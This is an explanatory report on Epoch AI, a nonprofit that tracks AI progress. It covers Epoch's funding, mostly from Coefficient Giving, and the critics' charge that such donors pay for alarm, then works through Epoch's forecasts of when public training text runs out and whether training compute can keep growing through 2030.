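# Epoch AI's findings on the pace of AI progress, and what they show about funder bias

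## Epoch AI, its funders and the charge that donors pay for alarm

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that measures how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing and tries to forecast its future course. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, tests new models, and reports on questions such as whether developers will run short of electricity or training text. Most of its donations come from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that critics accuse of paying for alarm about AI. Yet some of Epoch's best-known findings give reasons to expect slower progress, which makes its record useful for checking the accusation.

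Epoch began as a volunteer project. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, a small group started collecting data on hundreds of machine-learning models in 2021 because they believed the industry needed more rigour and less "hype and vibes". Their 2022 paper on the computing power behind those models did well, and they founded Epoch that April to expand the work. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* lists 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and a single large grant. Rethink Priorities, another nonprofit, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, meaning it lent Epoch its legal status and helped run its operations. Epoch left that arrangement in early 2025. In its review of that year, Epoch AI (2026) reported 21 full-time staff and a board of its own.

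Epoch AI's stated mission has widened. At its launch, it aimed to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It now says its goal is to improve society's understanding of what drives AI, how it progresses and what effects it has.

### What Epoch measures and publishes

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text and adjusts the parameters, over and over, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. These pieces are tokens, and a token is about 0.8 of an English word. Training compute is the total arithmetic that the process takes, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication. A rule of thumb for standard language models ties these quantities together:

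training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.6 trillion words, takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens quadruples the computing power needed. Epoch therefore studies text and computing power together. A company with plenty of chips but no fresh text can still train a bigger model, but the extra computing power will improve it less than if the company also had more text.

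Researchers measure what AI models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch's best-known benchmark is FrontierMath, a private collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* describes the original version as more than a hundred problems that Epoch wrote with over 70 mathematicians. A model's score is the share of problems it solves. Epoch has also published on the separate question of whether that score predicts anything about paid work or real research.

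Epoch's publications do not all carry equal authority. By its own count, Epoch AI released 14 reports and papers in 2025, along with 38 Data Insights (short analyses, each built around one chart) and 40 issues of its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. That was ten times as many newsletter issues as in 2024, while the number of reports and papers fell by 30%. *Gradient Updates* describes its signed essays as "shorter, more opinionated commentary" and warns that, unlike the formal reports and papers, they reflect their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse. Much of what people quote as "Epoch's view" is therefore the view of one or two named staff members, or of a guest. A signed essay arguing that full automation is decades away is good evidence of what Epoch lets its people publish, but much weaker evidence of what the organisation has concluded.

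Epoch AI's findings are also mixed, with some suggesting rapid progress and others suggesting limits. On September 28, 2026, it reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, faster than the price of any other transformative technology. Eleven days later it asked whether AI could yet automate AI research, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

### Who pays

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nine are from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025.

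| Date given by Epoch | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data centre tracker |
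| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

All other donations with a stated amount come to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving's share is about 96%. Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's money came in a single grant in October 2026, which was more than four times what Epoch spent in all of 2025. The smaller donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to work on AI risk, who gave $600,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has close ties to the same circle of donors and gave $646,000. Together with Coefficient Giving, these two account for about 98% of the total.

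Epoch and its funder give different dates for one of these grants. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* dates the $4,132,488 award to February 2025 and says it covers two years. (Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends.) Open Philanthropy also titled it "General Support (2025)" in its own list of grants. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* dates the grant to April 2024, as did an older version of the page, so the date is not a recent slip.

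Epoch's yearly totals suggest the earlier date is right. The gifts it dates to 2025 add up to about $9.96 million, and it reported raising $10.3 million that year from donors and clients together, so another $4.1 million would not fit. For 2024 it reported raising $7 million, but without the disputed grant, the only itemised gift that year would be $80,000 from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. Most likely Epoch secured the money in 2024 and the funder recorded the award the following February, around the time Epoch became a separate legal entity, though the connection to that change is a guess. The total is the same under either date because it counts the grant once.

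The 96% covers donations only. Epoch also sells research, but it does not publish its prices. Based on the yearly totals, Coefficient Giving's grants were roughly 59% of everything Epoch raised in 2024 and 83% in 2025.

Epoch's clients include most of the leading AI companies. OpenAI paid Epoch to develop FrontierMath (an arrangement that Epoch at first disclosed only to contributors who asked) and in 2026 commissioned an audit of its data. Google DeepMind has paid for a joint report and several evaluations, xAI for model evaluations, and Anthropic for a small pilot benchmark. Among investors, Bridgewater's AIA Labs bought consultations and Sequoia Capital Global Equities bought research on how far a newer style of training can scale. Epoch has also advised the European Union's AI Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and worked with EPRI, a research institute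 for the electricity industry, on how much power AI training will need.

Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investment makes sense as a hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial stake in an AI boom, and Epoch does not publish the size of the holding.

These interests mostly align. A donor worried about AI might welcome evidence of rapid progress because it makes the danger look urgent, and an AI company seeking capital or a shareholder might welcome it too. Nobody on the list has an obvious stake in evidence of slow progress, except possibly an investor betting against the boom. If money biases Epoch's results at all, it is more likely to bias them towards showing fast progress.

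Epoch counters this with a policy of neutrality. It does not lobby or recommend policies, though it will work out a policy's consequences, such as how many developers a rule based on training compute would cover. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world, and the organisation takes no side. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, promised in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) to share what the data show "rather than tailoring it to fit a narrative". He also listed five questions that Epoch asks before it takes on a partner, such as whether the work will be public. The current list adds a sixth, whether Epoch will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs". This is a better safeguard than a general promise, because somebody could notice if a client breached it. But it does not cover the private briefings that Epoch writes for some clients, and no rule of this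 kind can prevent the subtler influence that funders may have on which questions Epoch studies.

The funder has other close ties to Epoch. Tom Davidson advised Epoch at its launch while he worked at Open Philanthropy, and he now holds one of the four seats on its board. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's grants on AI governance, wrote in a testimonial for Epoch that the funder's strategy depends heavily on forecasts of AI's arrival and that Epoch's reports often supply the numbers. The funder's reliance on Epoch shows how close the two are, but it also gives the funder a practical reason to want the numbers to be right.

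### The charge

In 2011, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched what is now Coefficient Giving, and their fortune has supplied most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The founders and early staff sympathised with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible through evidence and reasoning. Many of its members came to believe that advanced AI might wipe out humanity and that preventing this outranks almost any other cause. According to The Next Web, these roots put the funder years ahead on AI safety and made it a target.

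Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has documented the charge in most detail. She mapped hundreds of organisations that work on "existential risk" from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, since convicted of fraud. By Weiss-Blatt's count, reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), they have spent more than $1 billion, with Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest source. She concludes that the movement is top-down, not grassroots. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, took up her research in November 2025. He called the network a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology.

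The strongest version of the argument is that funding can skew the debate even if nobody lies. Donors who already believe that AI is extremely dangerous pay for research groups, fellowships and journalism. They choose people who share that belief, and those people's salaries then depend on the danger staying credible. Officials and reporters hear many voices that seem independent, but a large share of them have the same funder. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, found that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in key congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* made the same complaint about a donor-funded programme that places reporters in major newsrooms.

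The critics disagree about who gains. Sacks wants light regulation and thinks the fear is holding American AI back. The Politico investigation suggested that the fear might benefit top AI companies with ties to the network. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, makes a milder criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are real. They object that this school of thought gets outsized resources, including $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Other critics think the funder has been too complacent about AI.

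The concentration of money is well documented, including in Epoch's own accounts. The evidence that the money changed public opinion is much weaker. Sacks pointed to polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Differences in the two countries' media, politics and recent economic histories could also explain that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. The funder replied that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both.

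In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt collects forum posts from 2011 onwards in which leading effective altruists privately ranked AI risk far above global poverty while advising one another to lead with poverty in public. The posts support her claim that the movement hid its priorities, but they also suggest that its leaders sincerely believed AI risk mattered more, long before there was a large AI safety field to earn a living from. Their sincerity would not rule out bias, because a sincere donor can fill a field with like-minded people as thoroughly as a cynical one can.

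Epoch has the kind of funder the charge describes. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records that Epoch's first grant came from the budget for "potential risks from advanced AI". If the charge holds for Epoch, its findings should lean towards the alarming side of what the evidence supports. Checking this requires knowing which findings are alarming, which is less obvious than it seems.

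### Pace, danger and baselines

A piece of research on AI may concern any of four things, which people often run together:

- an input that will run short, such as text, electricity or chips
- the rate of progress, meaning how quickly models get better
- what a test score means, for instance whether a model that passes a coding benchmark could do a programmer's job
- how dangerous AI is

A conclusion under one heading settles little about the others. Developers who run out of training text may find a substitute and keep the same pace. Models can improve quickly even if their test scores exaggerate what they do at work. Most of Epoch's research falls under the first three headings, but the charge against its funder is about fear, which falls under the fourth.

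Slower AI progress does not by itself make AI safer. Suppose a company is building an AI system to run a country's electricity grid, and the design has a hidden flaw with a one in ten chance of blacking out the country for a month. If the system takes twenty-five years to build instead of three, it is safer only if engineers use the extra twenty-two years to look for the flaw. Otherwise, the likelihood and length of a blackout stay the same. Someone who forecasts twenty-five years has given a reason for less hurry, but has not addressed whether the grid will be safe.

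Pace still matters to the charge, because a danger three years away attracts money and political attention that a distant one does not. Much of the emotion in the debate therefore comes from timelines, the field's term for forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level. A result that lengthens timelines makes the danger less urgent, whatever it implies about the final risk.

Whether a finding lengthens timelines depends on what it is compared with. A finding is "tempering" here if, supposing it is true, it gives reason to expect slower progress than a named claim or forecast does. In early 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", or artificial general intelligence, and Loi and colleagues read him as claiming that it could arrive that same year. In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity,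 told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10 percent of jobs within a decade. A forecast that AI will be able to do all remote work in twenty years is tempering compared with Altman's claim, but an economist who expects one job in ten to go by the mid-2030s would see it as predicting an upheaval with few precedents.

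## When will public human-written text run out?

One of Epoch's most widely reported findings is that developers may soon run short of text to train on. Language models learn mainly from text that people have put on the public web. People add to that text slowly, while the datasets behind the largest models have more than doubled in size every year. If both trends continue, a single training run will eventually need all the text on the public web. This finding is more cautious than the view that AI will keep improving as fast as companies can buy chips.

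Epoch published its first forecast in November 2022 and a heavily revised one in June 2024. The predicted date moved by about four years, and the reasons for the change help show how far to trust the forecast.

### How the estimate works

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Will we run out of data?*, which they rewrote for the 2024 forecast. They estimate how much usable text exists, project how much the largest training runs will use, and find the year in which the two amounts would be equal.

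To estimate the supply, the team started with the pages that search engines list. Google does not publish the size of its index, so the team picked 100 words whose frequency in ordinary web text they could measure, checked how many results Google reported for each, and worked out how many pages would produce those counts. This gave about 250 billion pages, with a plausible range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so these middle values imply roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which let each value vary over its range, had a median of 510 trillion.

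They also made a second estimate, based on the number of internet users and how much each one posts. It came to 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes text on closed platforms such as Facebook, so they treated it as an upper limit.

The effective data stock accounts for the poor quality of much web text and for developers' ability to train on the good text more than once. Filtering experiments suggested that between 10% and 40% of web text is useful for training once duplicates are gone. Other experiments suggested that repeated passes through a dataset could be as useful as having 3 to 15 times more text. The team capped this multiplier at 5, because higher values would require very wasteful training. A fifth of 510 trillion tokens, multiplied by four, is about 400 trillion. In their summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at about 300 trillion.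 Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, so the difference between the two estimates is small by comparison.

Epoch projected the demand for training text in two ways. The first projection assumes that datasets keep growing at their past rate, which was about 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The largest dataset in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, so at that rate datasets would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years.

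The second projection starts from training compute. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, developers get the best model by using about 20 tokens per parameter. This is compute-optimal training. Combined with the rule that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, it fixes the size of the dataset:

D = √(20C / 6)

Here D is the number of tokens and C is training compute in FLOP. Because of the square root, a company that increases its training compute a hundredfold needs only ten times as much text. The team applied the formula to a projection of the largest training run in each future year. The result closely matches the first projection until about 2030 and then flattens, because money, chips and electricity limit the growth of compute.

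Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight. Their median estimate is that training datasets will match the stock of public human-written text in 2028, with an 80% probability that this happens between 2026 and 2032. By then, a compute-optimal training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The size of the stock has only a modest effect on the date, because demand grows exponentially. If datasets grow 2.4 times a year, doubling the stock delays the date by less than ten months, and a tenfold error in the stock estimate shifts it by about 2.6 years. A change in the growth of demand matters much more. If developers stopped enlarging their datasets, the text would never run out.

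### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

The first forecast treated good text, other text and images separately. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, gave these median dates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Type of data | If past dataset growth continues | If datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
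| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The summary condensed the first row to "before 2026", which is probably why many people remember the forecast as 2026 when its central estimate was 2024. The authors warned that they had assumed no major advances in data efficiency, an assumption they called unrealistic. In 2022 they also polled some of their Epoch colleagues, who on average saw about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

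The 2022 team had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Two later findings raised that estimate. One group of researchers showed that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do. Because the web is so much larger, this increased the stock about fivefold. Another group found that models can train on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the stock by a further 2 to 5. Together, the findings raise the estimate to between 100 and 250 trillion tokens, which accounts for much of the rise to the new figure of 300 trillion.

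The larger estimate of the stock also explains almost the entire shift from 2024 to 2028. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, they take ln 30 / ln 2.4, or 3.9, more years to reach a stock 30 times larger.

Epoch's 2022 forecast was about right on demand. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 after training it on 15 trillion tokens, so developers passed 10 trillion roughly when Epoch had said they would. The forecast that they would run out of good text was wrong because Epoch had defined "high quality" too narrowly. The 300 trillion figure rests on the same kind of judgement about which text is useful, so it could be too high or too low.

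### How overtraining brings the date forward

The central forecast assumes compute-optimal training, but companies may not train that way. A model with fewer parameters costs less to run, so a company that expects heavy use may train a smaller model on more text than the 20-to-1 rule recommends. This practice, called overtraining, uses up text faster.

Let N be the number of parameters and k the overtraining factor, so that k = 1 is compute-optimal and k = 5 means 100 tokens per parameter. Then:

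C = 6ND and D = 20kN

The second equation gives N = D / 20k. Putting that into the first gives:

C = 0.3D² / k

For a given amount of text, the compute needed to use it all falls in proportion to k. If the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, developers reach that level earlier by ln k / ln 4 years. With a stock of 400 trillion tokens, the results are:

| Overtraining factor (k) | Compute that uses the whole stock | Years earlier | Date Epoch published |
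|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 2028 |
| 5 | 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.2 | 2027 |
| 100 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.3 | 2025 |

The simple formula reproduces the published dates well. (For k = 5 the paper gives a lower compute figure, about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which implies a stock nearer 300 trillion.)

To estimate how much companies would overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a simple company that maximises profit by choosing a model's size, its dataset and the price of using it. Depending on how strongly customers are assumed to respond to quality and price, the company stays close to compute-optimal training or overtrains by a factor of 5 or even 100. The researchers thought 5 was reasonable for the largest models, since overtraining those costs the most. Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version was overtrained by a factor of about 10.

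The extreme case was feasible in 2025. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released that July, as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is almost exactly the compute that would exhaust the stock at k = 100. No developer is known to have used its compute that way.

### What the press reported and what the authors expected

O'Brien (2024) covered the revised forecast for the Associated Press on the day it came out, in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*. Fortune ran the same article as *The AI gold rush is hitting a 'bottleneck'* (2024). Its headline added that this "could spell disaster for Google and Meta", and one subheading was "A 2- to 8-year cliff".

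Villalobos and colleagues concluded in the paper that "it is likely that we will be able to overcome this bottleneck" through synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training. In their summary, they reasoned that companies would spend far more on such techniques as text became scarce, and wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed". O'Brien's article leaves out these predictions, but it does say that the seriousness of the problem is debatable, and it quotes Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, who doubted that developers need ever larger models.

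Epoch is partly responsible for the gloomier reading. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author, told O'Brien that "there is a serious bottleneck here" and compared the hunt for text to a gold rush that depletes a natural resource. The paper also calls the bottleneck an "urgent challenge" for AI's long-term progress. A reporter could fairly take the warning from the interview and the paper's introduction, but the authors' view that the industry would cope appears only in the conclusion.

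The alarm in these headlines was about the prospects of AI companies. Readers who believed them would have expected AI progress to slow, which is nearly the opposite of the fear that critics accuse Epoch's funder of paying for. O'Brien also described Epoch's funders as proponents of effective altruism, a movement that has "poured money into mitigating AI's worst-case risks".

O'Brien's article makes one technical mistake that others have repeated. It describes overtraining as training on the same sources many times, and *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), a paper on computing with phones and other small devices, likewise defines it as excessive reuse of data. Reusing text makes the supply last longer, while overtraining uses it up sooner.

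The superseded date was also still appearing in news coverage in August 2026. 凤凰网's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, gave the revised range of 2026 to 2032, then added that high-quality text might run out as early as 2026. The second claim comes from the forecast that Epoch had replaced two years earlier.

### Ways round the limit

The formula behind compute-optimal training shows how far developers could get by making their models bigger without any new text:

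L = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

L is the part of a model's prediction error that better training can remove, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If the text runs out, D stays fixed, and so does the second term. A developer can still shrink the first term towards zero by adding parameters, which is called "undertraining". Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could improve models as much as up to another hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training would, but that it would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute. They estimated that this could sustain three to six years of slowing progress before a plateau. If text did run out in 2028, the plateau would arrive between about 2031 and 2034.

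Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, could add much more. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But quality is a problem, because models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose the rarer features of human writing, which researchers call model collapse. Papernot compared it to photocopying a photocopy. Sam Altman told a United Nations event in 2024 that there would be "something very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion synthetic tokens.

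The problem is smaller where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in twenty attempts. A program can discard the nineteen failures, and the developer can train the model on the success, which is better than the model's usual output. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems, on synthetic data alone. In 2024 it was less clear whether anything similar would work for essays or legal advice, where no program can reliably tell good answers from bad.

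Epoch has raised its estimate of how much images and video could add to the supply of training data. The 2024 paper valued an image or a second of video at about 30 tokens of text, and concluded that the world's stock was too small to prevent a bottleneck. Epoch's later report on scaling to 2030 suggested that such material might triple the supply, according to The Decoder. In September 2025, *AI in 2030* raised this to tenfold or more. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how many tokens of text an image is worth, which nobody has measured well. At the 2.4-fold annual growth rate, tripling the supply would delay the shortage by 15 months and a tenfold increase would delay it by 2.6 years, but only if models learn as much from video as from the text it replaces.

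The remaining options look weaker. Using private messages and posts on closed platforms would delay the date when text runs out by about a year and a half, and would be a grave breach of privacy. Companies could pay people to write, but ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Better training methods may help more. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about 60% a year, partly because newer methods get more out of the same text, though nobody knows how large that part is.

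### What had happened by late 2026

Epoch AI's table of training datasets runs to August 2025. Rearranging the overtraining formula to k = 0.3D² / C gives a rough idea of how far some of the larger models in it departed from compute-optimal training:

| Model | Date | Tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 15 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 9 |
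| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 16 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 20 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 26 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 36 |

The values of k are approximate. All the models here except the two Llama 3 versions use a fraction of their parameters for each token, while the 20-to-1 rule comes from models that use all of them.

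The forecast of demand held up over this period. Between April 2024 and April 2025, the largest dataset in the table grew 2.4 times, from 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, which matches the rate in the 2024 paper. But the growth had a different cause from the one in the central forecast. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with far more text and less compute than Meta had used for Llama 3-70B. Other developers did not follow. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, used barely more text than Meta had used fifteen months earlier.

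Epoch AI has estimated that training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year in the 2024 paper, 2.7 in *AI in 2030*, and 3.7 in its table of datasets. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, datasets would reach 300 trillion in late 2027 at the lowest rate and around the end of 2026 at the highest. Both dates fall within the published range.

The table lists 150 trillion training tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, half the effective stock. If correct, this figure would change the conclusion and imply overtraining by a factor of about 1,400. But the figure for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day is only 23 trillion. The larger figure is probably a poor estimate, so it is safer not to rely on it.

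Other evidence suggests that good text was scarce well before anyone had used all of it:

- Members of OpenAI's team said in 2025 that from GPT-4.5 onwards they were "much more data bound" in some respects, according to a transcript in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI trained that model partly on text from commercial partners and on the output of smaller models, as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports.
- AI companies have been buying used books in lots of 1,000 to a million, and booksellers' sales have risen fivefold within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese technology article from July 2026.
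- Only 1.3% of web content is in Chinese, and Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028, according to Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*.

AI companies are buying books by the million, which is weak evidence that the 2024 revision raised its estimate of the stock of text too much. The revision raised the estimate partly because filtered web pages seemed to be as good as books. If they were perfect substitutes, companies would have little reason to buy so many books. The evidence is weak because the companies may also want a cleaner legal position on copyright.

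The largest models might gain less from reusing text than Epoch assumed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that larger models overfit sooner on repeated data, meaning that they start to memorise it instead of learning general patterns. In the same paper, strong weight decay, a technique that keeps a model's parameters small, cut the overfitting by about 70%. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds diminishing returns as developers use more compute on a fixed dataset. Neither result clearly moves the estimated stock outside its tenfold interval.

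Jassem (2026) reports in *Creeping AI* that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. This makes new human text harder to find, but it hardly affects the forecast, because most of the stock of human text already existed and the forecast was based on growth of at most 10% a year.

The authors expected new techniques to keep progress going, and so far they have. The most important has been reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It needs very little human writing. For DeepSeek's R1 model, *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers led to trillions of tokens of generated text. Such synthetic data is now also used in pretraining, the earlier stage in which models used to learn almost entirely from human writing. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining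 Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes rephrased web pages as an alternative to repeating the originals. In February 2026, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, gave students at Berkeley a lecture on the subject, *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*.

This shift weakens the forecast's assumption, built into the formula D = √(20C / 6), that all training compute adds to demand for text. Companies now spend some of that compute on reinforcement learning. They may also need less compute overall. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less than GPT-4.5, because it had improved the later stages of training. Demand for human text could therefore grow more slowly than either projection implies. Epoch drew a similar conclusion in *AI in 2030*, where one heading is "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". Both of its major updates since 2022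 have made the limit look further off or easier to avoid, so the finding now gives less reason to expect AI progress to slow than when Epoch first published it.

Researchers disagree about whether data is still the main constraint. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls it "the true limiting factor" because the web grows roughly linearly while computing power grows exponentially. The paper lists non-English text, mathematics, medicine and good code as especially scarce. Developers can generate more mathematics and code because programs can check much of it. Medical notes and text in minority languages are harder to replace, so those shortages may last even if general models keep improving.

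Nobody outside the leading companies can yet check the central claim, that a single training run will use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032. The period has only just begun, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish the size of their datasets. It is also too early to know how well synthetic data works in subjects where programs cannot check the answers. If it works poorly there, AI could keep improving quickly at mathematics and programming while progress in other work slows, and a single date for "running out" would not describe either trend.

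## Can the growth of training compute continue?

Besides text, developers need chips, electricity and enough time to train a larger model. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep increasing the training compute of the largest models about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow from around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. That would be as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text.

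Epoch looked at four things that might stop this, and estimated the largest run that each would allow in 2030:

| Possible limit | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power from sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays inside the computation) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

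### Electric power

Epoch based its power estimate on a run whose details were public. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 accounts for up to 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, developers to double efficiency again by using less precise arithmetic, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of Meta's run, or 6 gigawatts (GW). All the data centres in the United States were then drawing about 20 GW on average.

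Epoch thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. By comparison, the industrial sites that use the most power, such as aluminium smelters, draw around 1 GW. A company can also split a training run between sites. During training, the chips process a batch of text, work out how the parameters should change, and combine their results before they start the next batch. Distant sites therefore need to exchange data only once per batch, and a fibre loop linking the main US data centres would add about a tenth of a second per batch. The links would have to carry enormous amounts of data, but extra fibre costs little compared with the chips.

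To estimate how much power one company could assemble this way, Epoch projected that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW, and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If the best-supplied company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

The 30 GW is the difference between two larger forecasts, so it is sensitive to both. At 10% growth, the low end of what Epoch considered achievable, total capacity would reach only about 71 GW. That leaves 11 GW for AI and roughly 3 GW for the largest run, half of what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs. But if compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of two is equivalent to six months of growth.

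The grid is a bigger obstacle to expanding the power supply than money is. Epoch estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as its chips, and companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years. But new transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants in the US had recently been waiting an average of five years for a grid connection. Epoch therefore assumed that supply would not exceed existing forecasts by utilities and independent analysts.

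### Chip production

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data quickly. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and in 2024 it had spare capacity. The 2 million H100s expected that year would have used about 5% of its capacity for that generation of chip. The shortages were in memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory and processor into one unit.

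Packaging is hard to expand because a new plant needs specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and much of their growth came from converting lines that had made ordinary computer memory. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity by 60% a year. Epoch projected from plans like these that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

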